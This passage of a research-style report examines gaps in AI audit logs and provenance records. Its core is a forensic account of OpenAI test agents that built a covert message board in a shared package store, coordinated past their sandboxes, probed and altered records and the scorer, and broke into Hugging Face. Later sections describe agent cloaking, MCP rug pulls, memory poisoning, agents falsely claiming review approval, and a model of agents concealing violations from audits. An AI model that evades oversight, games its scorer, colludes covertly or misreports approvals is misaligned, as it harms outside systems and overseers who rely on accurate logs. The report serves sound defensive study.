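### Pages visited and pages cited

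A chatbot that searches the web leaves a list of pages it retrieved and a list of pages it cited. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, Yang and colleagues compared these lists for 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. Eleven versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar gave the answers on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each answer, the researchers calculated an *attribution gap*, the number of relevant pages in the search log minus the number of those pages the answer cited.

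Many answers had no gap, while others had large ones, so a single average would hide the difference. Strauss and colleagues used a hurdle model, which has two parts. A logistic regression estimates the chance that an answer has any gap. A second regression, for counts above zero, estimates how large the gap is when there is one. It uses a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary widely. The expected gap is the product of the two:

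*E(gap) = P(gap > 0) × E(gap | gap > 0)*

The last three rows of the table give the model's estimates for a typical question about current affairs. The rest are simple counts.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no search in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
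| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Chance of any gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Average gap when there is one | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Expected gap | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

Gemini and Sonar have almost the same expected gap for different reasons. Sonar read many pages and cited about half of them, while Gemini read fewer and usually cited none. An answer with no logged search must have drawn its content from training or from a search that the log omits, yet its gap is zero, the same as for an answer with perfect citations.

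Strauss and colleagues assume that every page in the log was relevant, because providers appear to filter out irrelevant pages. But a system can retrieve a page and ignore it, so the gap counts inputs and is not a strict lower bound on the number of omitted influences.

The more serious problem is that the providers supplied the search logs. GPT-4o looks almost perfect in the table, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages that were not in its log. Either the model cited those pages from memory or the log was incomplete. Strauss and colleagues think that OpenAI mostly disclosed only the pages the model later cited. If a system reads ten pages and cites two, and the log lists only those two, the measured gap is zero instead of eight.

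Later data suggest how much the result depended on disclosure. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about internet providers to GPT-5.4 nano through OpenAI's API, which by then returned a list of sources for each search. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3, and all 22,315 cited addresses were on these lists. The gap between pages consulted and pages cited was therefore about 23, compared with almost none in the 2025 study. A change in disclosure is a likely cause, but the studies also used different questions and models, so the difference can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

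Differences between providers have also changed. In Chen and Koudas's main collection, Gemini gave no citation in 16% of answers and Perplexity gave none in 96%, roughly the reverse of the 2025 pattern. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched in 50.3% of requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 88.2% and Sonar in all of them.

That audit also found that a model and the product built on it can behave very differently. In English, GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 websites through the API, while ChatGPT cited 641, so an auditor can learn little about one from a log of the other.

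Even a full list of sources leaves out what the model learned in training. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages mentioned that brand. Some of those names may have come from pages that the model consulted but didn't cite, so the figure does not isolate what the model recalled from training.

An experiment by Chen and Koudas gives better evidence. They had the model rank products from fixed descriptions, without search, and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The difference must come from what the model had learned about the brands. Comparing citations with a search log could not reveal this, because neither includes what the model learned in training.

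### File access missing from Copilot's audit log

Companies often rely on audit logs to find out who has opened a sensitive file. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can open files on a user's behalf, and the log should then record the interaction and the file. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio was trying to generate log entries to test a product and noticed that certain ordinary ways of asking for a summary produced the summary but no record of the file.

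Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes Microsoft's response to the flaw. The researcher reported it at once, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed. On 2 August, Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and the researcher could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It declined to issue a CVE number, which would have put the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on the grounds that customers did not need to install anything. On 14 August, it told the researcher it had no plans to inform customers.

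The only account of Microsoft's position here comes from Pistachio, which sells a product that depends on these logs. Still, the decision not to notify customers is hard to defend, because customers might need to do more than install a fix. A hospital or law firm that had used the log to rule out access to a file would need to know to check again. Pistachio warns that logs from before 18 August may be incomplete for any organisation that used Copilot. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier, so the affected period could be long.

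### Missing events in Copilot Studio

Microsoft also sells Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. Its documentation lists the administrative changes that the audit log should record. Datadog Security Labs tested this list in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). The researchers created an agent, made changes that should have produced entries, waited 24 hours, and searched the log.

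The log had no entries for sharing an agent, publishing a new version, changing how users sign in to it, or changing the settings for recording its conversations. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users and turned off the recording of their conversations without either change appearing in the log.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog finds the missing entries |
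| 2 September | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates the problem "important" |
| 5 October | Microsoft has fixed all four by this date |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two are missing again |
| 16 January 2026 | One of the two now appears some of the time |
| 2 March | Microsoft says that it cannot reproduce the fault |
| 10 March | Datadog publishes, with both still unreliable |

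Microsoft was more responsive here than in Pistachio's account, but the dispute over the last two events was still open when Datadog published. Those two events record changes to sign-in and to the recording of conversations, which an investigator would most want to see. Datadog had also reported a fifth event as missing. Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and changed the documentation.

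The testers found both flaws because they knew what they had done and could look for the entry. A customer who only reads the log can't tell that an entry is missing, because the log looks the same as it would if nobody had opened the file that day. Customers could run similar tests, but they would have to repeat them, because an entry that appeared in October was missing in November.

Customers would also need many trials to detect an intermittent fault. If 100 test actions all appear in the log, the true rate of missing entries could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to actions like the ones tested. Copilot's flaw depended on how the user worded the request, so a customer who tested one wording a hundred times could have found no missing entries.

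## A forensic case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Unlike Copilot's testers, investigators at OpenAI in July 2026 started with a known outcome and had to find its causes. Agents in one of the company's internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to, and their instructions didn't explain why hundreds of them had done it together, since OpenAI had intended each one to work alone.

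In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. It could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and that the sandboxes shared. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised that it could create directories in the store and that other agents could read their names. It created one whose name was a request for help. Others answered the same way, which turned the store into a covert channel. An agent needed only the permissions for installing packages to post there.

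Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

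### One run's declared lineage and its other influences

A provenance log for one of these runs would have listed the model, the ExploitGym task, the tools, and OpenAI's instructions, which allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness. But once an agent found the board, it also received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR notes that the agent may have taken these as instructions.

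OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. This looks like control influence, because the message seems to have determined whether the agent acted but supplied none of the code it ran.

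In another case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent dropped it. An investigator who works backwards from harmful actions would never find this influence, because the agent never sent the email.

The spread of content was easier to follow. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords or access keys on the internet and posted them to the board. An investigator can search other runs for the same strings.

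The source of an assignment could be several runs away. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. Of 30 runs METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

The published ExploitGym paper also had a large effect on the agents. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But some had read the paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They shared this belief on the board, and agents spent much of their later work trying to get past the check, including by searching Hugging Face for details of the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed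 by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used an AI model to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It assigned each agent one or more motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
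| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' stated reasons may be incomplete. An agent might have joined mainly because the others had, but written only that it wanted the scorer's code. Peers therefore probably influenced more agents than the 25 with assignments.

### Early sightings of the message board

Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same store since May, before the July board appeared. OpenAI staff saw signs of this at least twice before the attack.

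| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | None reported |
| About 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent using the board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents probe the research network | An alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff let the test continue |
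| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the store down | Responders find an unauthorised administrator account and take the store offline |
| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt store, which clears the board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
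| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI computer cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in |

On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the store as a message board and to move through the network. But OpenAI writes that on 5 July neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The responders that day had evidence of a break-in to the store, so they removed credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. OpenAI does not explain why the earlier observations did not reach them. It says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the decision of 27 June.

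A conversation was hard to notice in the store's own records because the messages sat in fields meant for file locations, among millions of other entries. The account field would have been little help in identifying which agent had written a file, because OpenAI had given many of the agents the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI removed this credential from new runs after the July outage, but agents could post to the new board without logging in.

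The agents' written reasoning was far more explicit. One wrote, "There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this sort of behaviour, the claim doesn't show how well the monitors would have detected behaviour OpenAI had not seen before.

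Hugging Face could see even less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know whose it was. Nearly two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions and still wrote of a single agent. Hugging Face could count the attacker's actions from its own logs, but only OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents had carried them out.

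### The influence of the earlier board on training

Clearing the board on 6 July deleted the messages but could not undo any effect on the model. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet through the store. The log of a run on 8 July would not show this.

OpenAI later searched the reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of teaching models to collaborate through an official tool, and that training then reinforced it. This "likely" made it easier for the model to think of using the store as a message board in July.

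The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a comparable model without the board. According to METR's account, the agent that founded the main July board spent about seven hours experimenting with directories and studying its task before it thought of using directory names to ask for help. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board earlier that day.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is a framework for investigating such events that covers development practices as well as an agent's tools and reasoning. METR had detailed evidence about tools and reasoning, but its agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to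 be able to search training data and, for more thorough investigations, to remove parts of it and measure the effect.

### Matching messages to their writers

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They relied mainly on two sets of records.

The first was a copy of the part of the store that had served as the main board. It contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz", a prefix that put messages at the top of a listing. Most of these "zz" entries were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

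The second set consisted of about 1,300 transcripts. Each recorded the actions and reasoning of one agent, and many were millions of tokens long.

A board entry contained a message and usually a name, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

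The investigators instead identified the writer of each message by searching the transcripts for the point where an agent had posted it, and they also searched for the points where other agents had read it. Finding both connects two runs, which neither run's log could do alone. The reader's transcript might contain the full message, but only as something the package store had returned, while the reason for sending it was in the writer's transcript.

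The investigators used the same method to estimate how much was missing. If they picked messages at random and could not find the writers of a fifth of them, about a fifth of all messages came from agents or periods outside their transcripts. They needed this check because OpenAI had chosen the transcripts.

| Transcripts searched | Messages in the sample | Share with a known writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
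| About 285, chosen for signs of the intrusion | 15 about the attack | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| The same 285, in a larger check by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| About 1,300, mostly chosen by a search for the board's location | 100 on any subject | 99 of 100 |

With a result of 3 in 15, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI's larger check gave a figure of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. The investigators had told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a larger set. It built that set by searching for every ExploitGym run by either model that mentioned the board's location in the store during the week. The original search was for known steps of the break-in, a method that tends to miss agents that contributed in other ways.

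In the final sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and identified only the agent in another six. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts account for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. "Well over 95%" is slightly generous for a sample of this size, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

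The sample also measures the share of messages rather than agents. Suppose the transcripts lacked 200 agents that had each posted one message. Their posts would make up 0.3% of the roughly 63,000 messages, so a sample of 100 would probably include none of them. Sampling messages also cannot detect agents that read the board but never posted. The search for the board's location should have found most such agents, but the tracing did not test this.

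### Records that stayed missing

The copy of the main board left out conversations that agents had through other parts of the store, files on an outside service, and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store. METR thinks this is about right but did not check it carefully. METR found signs of the outside channels in the transcripts it had, and these signs suggested that the channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

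The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. This is a serious gap for studying influence, because a message can affect an action only if the agent read it first. The investigators used the times recorded when an agent happened to see a clock, and estimated the rest from the number of steps in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test over-represented stretches where known times were close together. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack's growth over a day, but sometimes not to determine which of two agents had an idea first.

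Some sandboxes also reset during a run, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript. Its messages stayed on the board. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent later noticed two of its own messages, which were among the 100 sampled, and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Its lost work could then influence it through the board, as another agent's messages could.

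### Limits on the investigation

OpenAI chose the questions and the period for METR's review. The period officially ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts METR examined came from 7 July or later. The review's scope excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its response.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its desire not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction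 decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators spent those credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. It did most of the analysis because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used a stolen credential to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents on the board had approved the change, which treats the board as having the authority to approve it.

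METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but doubts that it would have detected them. The findings that depend least on the model's judgement, such as the number of board entries, are therefore more reliable than the counts of motives. The coverage estimate falls in between, because a person can check a claimed match by comparing the message with the transcript.

### Where the two accounts differ

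OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In METR's analysis of 100 agents, around 60% were primarily trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% were primarily looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The two accounts are closer than these descriptions suggest, because OpenAI's shorter summary also says that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the correct flag, and METR acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that finds past solutions may also learn from them how the scorer works.

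The two reports also differ on whether the records were intact. METR found that agents had altered records of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, whereas OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but this isn't clear from either report.

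OpenAI and METR give different times for the first message, which shows how much interpretation a log entry may need. OpenAI lists the first message on the rebuilt store at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, roughly seven hours after the agent that wrote it discovered how to create directories. OpenAI's entry is probably one of that agent's early experiments. The log would contain a successful request to create a directory whether the agent was experimenting or leaving a message, and only the agent's reasoning shows whether it expected anyone to read the name.

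### How much difference the board made

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Nobody has measured how many of them would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR could not rerun any of its steps with the messages removed. METR's transcripts also contain only agents that found the board, so there is no comparison group.

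Agents that never found the board would be an imperfect comparison anyway, because their tasks and budgets differed from those of the agents that did. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time might have misbehaved on its own. For example, on 13 May an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and OpenAI's account does not mention any help from other agents.

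Still, there is good evidence that the messages mattered. Participation rose from about 20% of agents to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Several agents cited particular posts when they changed course. Vaid's experiments on cheating among teammates make it more plausible that the posts influenced them. Agents also got credentials and working code from the board that most would not have found alone. The board's influence on the attack was probably large, but any exact figure would be a guess.

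After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the standard instructions and harness from its public products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. A log of the July runs would have listed the sparser instructions that OpenAI used for testing, since they were part of the declared lineage. Those instructions were probably an important cause of the incident, even though they did not tell any agent to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether the models in the later test had access to a message board.

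The incident shows that agents can turn an ordinary shared service into a channel and use it to organise a serious attack, while the people responsible for them misread or miss the signs. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, at most around 6%, found the board. The test combined impossible tasks, very long runs, reduced safeguards and a model trained for persistence. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI. To estimate how common it is, investigators would have to search the shared services of companies where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

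## Security tests: what attackers exploit in the gap

No outside attacker took part in the July incident. Someone trying to misdirect an agent can choose influences that leave an ordinary-looking log, without altering any entries. An auditor may then draw the wrong conclusion from accurate entries. Security researchers have described several ways to do this and tested some of them.

### The address and the page behind it

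Line 4 of the invoice log gives the address of Harlow's payment-details page and the word "success". An auditor who opens that address will probably assume the agent saw the same page.

This can be wrong even when nobody is attacking. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of web pages in October 2026 with a simple program that downloads pages without running their scripts. Servers report success with the status code 200, but 20.9% of the pages that arrived with this code lacked their main content. The program had instead received an empty frame, a test for bots, an error message or only part of the text. A language model labelled the pages, and a review of a sample suggests the true share is somewhat lower. An auditor using an ordinary browser would often miss the problem. Where a full browser received the main content, 11.4% of the simple program's supposedly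 successful downloads were still unusable.

Three lightweight checks caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. They measure the length of the text, compare it with the site's reply to a made-up address, and detect redirects to the homepage. They wouldn't help against a well-made false page, which is as long and complete as a real one.

A site can show such a page only to agents, a practice known as cloaking. Agents are easy to single out because their browsing software has recognisable traits, and some companies publish details that identify their agents. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a small internal documentation site for programmers. Human visitors saw the documentation, while agents saw a request to identify themselves with a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked with all three models tested in the coding tool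 Cursor: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and the models date from 2025, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work today. Zychlinski suggests several defences, such as disguising agents as ordinary browsers and having a separate model with few permissions read web pages, but did not test them. If the log records only the page's address, an auditor who visits it will find harmless documentation and may conclude that the agent leaked the key by mistake.

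Even a saved copy of the page can mislead, because the page may change after the agent reads it and before it acts. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this interval, which usually lasts seconds because the model needs time to choose an action. They define a vulnerability as a case where the page changes in the meantime and

*target(a, page when read) ≠ target(a, page when acted on)*

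so the same action *a* applies to a different button or value than the agent intended. For example, an agent told to stay under a certain price might see an acceptable one and decide to buy. The price then rises while the "confirm" button stays where it was. The log would show an acceptable price and a click on the right button, and both entries would be correct.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on artificial and real websites and found that the weakness was widespread. They show that it can arise without malice, using a Forbes homepage where a late-loading advertisement covered part of the area a reader would click. Their defence monitors the page while the model is choosing an action and cancels it if a relevant part of the page has changed. This shortens the exposed interval to roughly a tenth of a second.

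### Tools that change after approval

A log usually identifies a tool by name, which an auditor can compare with a list of approved tools. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and other companies often run those tools. Each tool's description goes into the agent's context window, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent, even if the agent never uses the tool.

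In an attack called a rug pull, a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and changes it later. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with first describing the attack. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information. Because the tool keeps its name and version number, every line of the log would still match the approved list.

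According to *ETDI*, the programs that connect agents to MCP tools typically don't check a tool's definition again after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a threat catalogue published in March, reports that these programs still don't alert users when a definition changes. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that the protocol has no way to tie an approval to one exact version of a description. These papers analyze how the software works, so they show that attackers have an opportunity but not how often they succeed.

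If the log stored a fingerprint of the tool's definition with each call, an auditor could see that the definition had changed, and roughly when. But *MCP-38* also describes providers that change a tool's code without changing its description. The fingerprint would then stay the same, and only the provider's own records could show what had happened.

### Trusted sources with planted text

A digital signature on a document shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. If an intruder rewrites the payment details on Harlow's server, the web address and the site's security certificate are still genuine. The log correctly lists Harlow as the source, and a rule that accepts account numbers only from the supplier's site would let the payment through.

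Published tests of a compromised signed source are scarce. The closest evidence concerns AI search services, which may cite a public post within days of its publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment with posts about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion. Whether a post was cited depended heavily on the combination of service and topic. Qwen, for example, cited the product and opinion posts on the first day but never cited the concept posts.

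The researchers deleted all the posts after day 11. Citations became less common, but another service, Doubao, still cited the deleted posts about the invented concept on days 12 to 15. Likely reasons include saved copies of the pages and slow updates to search indexes. If an agent relied on such an answer, its log could contain a genuine citation to a page that no longer exists. An auditor would have no text to judge and might dismiss the missing page as an ordinary broken link.

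Signing the log itself has a similar limit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that even records made inside protected hardware can mislead a reader who takes them as evidence about the whole run when they cover only part of it.

### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false text into an agent's memory, and a later session retrieves it. If the text leads to a payment on Tuesday, an auditor will naturally start with Tuesday's log. That log lists the text's origin as "memory", which makes it sound like something the firm already knew.

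An attacker doesn't need access to the agent's memory store. Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages, send emails or add entries to a shared database, but cannot change the agent's instructions, weights or software. The agent reads the attacker's text and saves it as part of its normal work. Zychlinski cites AgentPoison, a 2024 attack in which harmful examples planted among an agent's stored documents cause a wrong action long afterward.

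TaintBench has scenarios of this kind, but it measures whether a tracker finds the connection, not how often the attack works. The tests of shared memory give some indication of that, because ordinary notes often changed other users' results without any attacker. An attacker could cause the same effect by writing a note that fits a task the agent often performs.

Delay also helps the attacker. Suppose the firm deletes its logs after 90 days but keeps the agent's memory indefinitely. If the agent first uses a planted note 100 days after it was stored, the firm will already have deleted the only record of where the note came from.

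### How a false claim acquires a trusted origin

A planted claim becomes harder to recognise each time a component rewrites and saves it. Suppose an attacker posts a false remark about Harlow on a trade forum. The payables agent reads it while looking into a late delivery and saves a summary. That night, the firm's records service, which also uses a language model, merges the agent's notes into the supplier database.

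| Step | Text at this step | Origin in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reads the forum | "I hear Harlow no longer wants phone calls about new bank details" | Outside web page, untrusted |
| Agent saves a summary | "Harlow does not want phone calls about new bank details" | Payables agent |
| Records service updates the database | "Phone confirmation: not required" | Supplier database, updated by records service |

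The origin recorded at each step is correct if it means the component that wrote the text, but an auditor will probably take it to mean the source of the claim. The second step drops the words "I hear", which might have made a reader cautious, and by the third an anonymous rumour has become a field in the firm's own database. The next agent to pay Harlow may skip the phone call because the official record permits it.

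Repetition makes this worse. If three agents read the same forum post and each saves a note, the records service will find three internal notes that look like independent confirmation, although they all come from that post.

In Cai and colleagues' patient-note case, the planted request also passed through a summary before it affected the memo. Their tracker could still find the connection because the log contained the original page.

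The W3C standard can represent the full chain if each component declares what its text was derived from. If the records service enters only its own name, the payment's declared lineage goes back only as far as the supplier database.

### The account and the actor

The invoice log lists the accounts office as the requester of the payables agent's action. Auditors rely on such fields to decide who is responsible, but an account name shows only whose credentials the software used. Many agents in the July incident shared one credential. In tests by So and colleagues, agents usually acted in the wrong account when their memory held another user's login. Those tests had no attacker, but someone able to write to the memory could plant a login to cause the same error.

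When an employee delegates work to an agent, the agent's actions carry the employee's authority, even if a planted instruction caused them. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards process, therefore separates three facts that a log should establish: what the agent did, whether it had permission, and why it believed it should act. A log can accurately record a payment but omit that the belief behind it came from a tool result the memory system had already marked as suspect.

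The draft also lists ways an action can depart from what somebody authorised. The actor may have no authority, the delegation may have expired, or an attacker may have inserted a false delegation. The draft proposes a record format and includes no test results.

Approvals can be misread in the same way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who measured failed fetches) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2% of them, an agent evaded monitoring in a severe way, and some agents falsely stated that a review agent had approved their work. If a log takes its "approved by" field from the agent's own message, it can record an approval that never happened.

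### How audits can encourage concealment

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by economists Gans and Holden (2026), models how audits affect agents that can hide evidence, for example by rewriting their command history or carrying out a step in a part of the system with less logging. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations and lead the remaining violators to conceal more.

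In the model, a provider writes the agent's objective and commits to auditing a random share of its actions. The agent understands the rules. It chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal. A simplified version of its calculation is

*payoff from violating = g − c − q × d × S*

where *g* is the gain over behaving properly, *c* the cost of concealment, *q* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and *S* the sanction. The agent violates if the payoff is positive.

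These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and do not come from Gans and Holden. Suppose that 60 agents would gain 1 point each from a violation and 40 would gain 5. The sanction is 10 points. An audit finds an open violation 90% of the time and a concealed one 10% of the time. An agent loses 2 points by concealing a violation.

| | 10% of actions audited | 50% of actions audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
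| The 60 agents with a gain of 1 | Violate openly | Comply |
| The 40 agents with a gain of 5 | Violate openly | Violate and conceal |
| Violations | 100 | 40 |
| Violations detected, on average | 9 | 2 |
| Share of violations detected | 9% | 5% |

More auditing reduces violations by 60%, but detected violations fall by 78%, so a provider that counts only detected violations would overestimate the improvement. Concealing a violation takes 2 points from the violator. At the lower audit rate, this isn't worthwhile, because an open violator expects to lose only 0.9 points to sanctions. At the higher rate, the expected loss to sanctions rises to 4.5 points for an open violation, and concealment reduces it to 0.5.

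Gans and Holden also show when rare audits can deter every agent. The evidence must survive concealment, the agent must not be able to learn beforehand which actions the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to impose a sanction greater than the loss of the task's reward. In the example, auditing 10% of actions would be enough if the sanction were above 300 points, because even a concealed violation would then have a negative payoff.

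If an agent can erase the evidence completely and doing so uses up 2 points, a violation that gains it 5 points always leaves it 3 points ahead, however often the provider audits and however large the sanction. The provider then has to make concealment use up more points or make violations less attractive. For example, it could give the agent 4 points for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task properly. The gain from violating would then fall from 5 points to 1, which is less than the 2 points needed to erase the evidence. With half of all actions audited, the agent would also do better by stopping than by violating openly.

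Under this model, an agent that can work through an unrecorded channel can easily conceal what it does, and that concealment becomes more valuable as auditing increases elsewhere. Heavier supervision could therefore lead agents to use gaps they had no reason to use when supervision was light.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face incident. They conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived, but the sanction was too weak. They also conclude that the form of scoring was fixed in advance, which gave an agent reason to learn about it. On a task that an agent could not solve properly, stopping earned nothing and disqualification took away at most the credit for that task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. This explanation fits the facts well, but it doesn't test the model, because they already knew what had happened when they published.

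Gans and Holden's result is a prediction, not a measurement. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, notes that their paper doesn't test the proposed controls in a working company network. A real agent may also misjudge the chance of an audit, and Gans and Holden point out that a nominal sanction doesn't necessarily change how an agent ranks its options.

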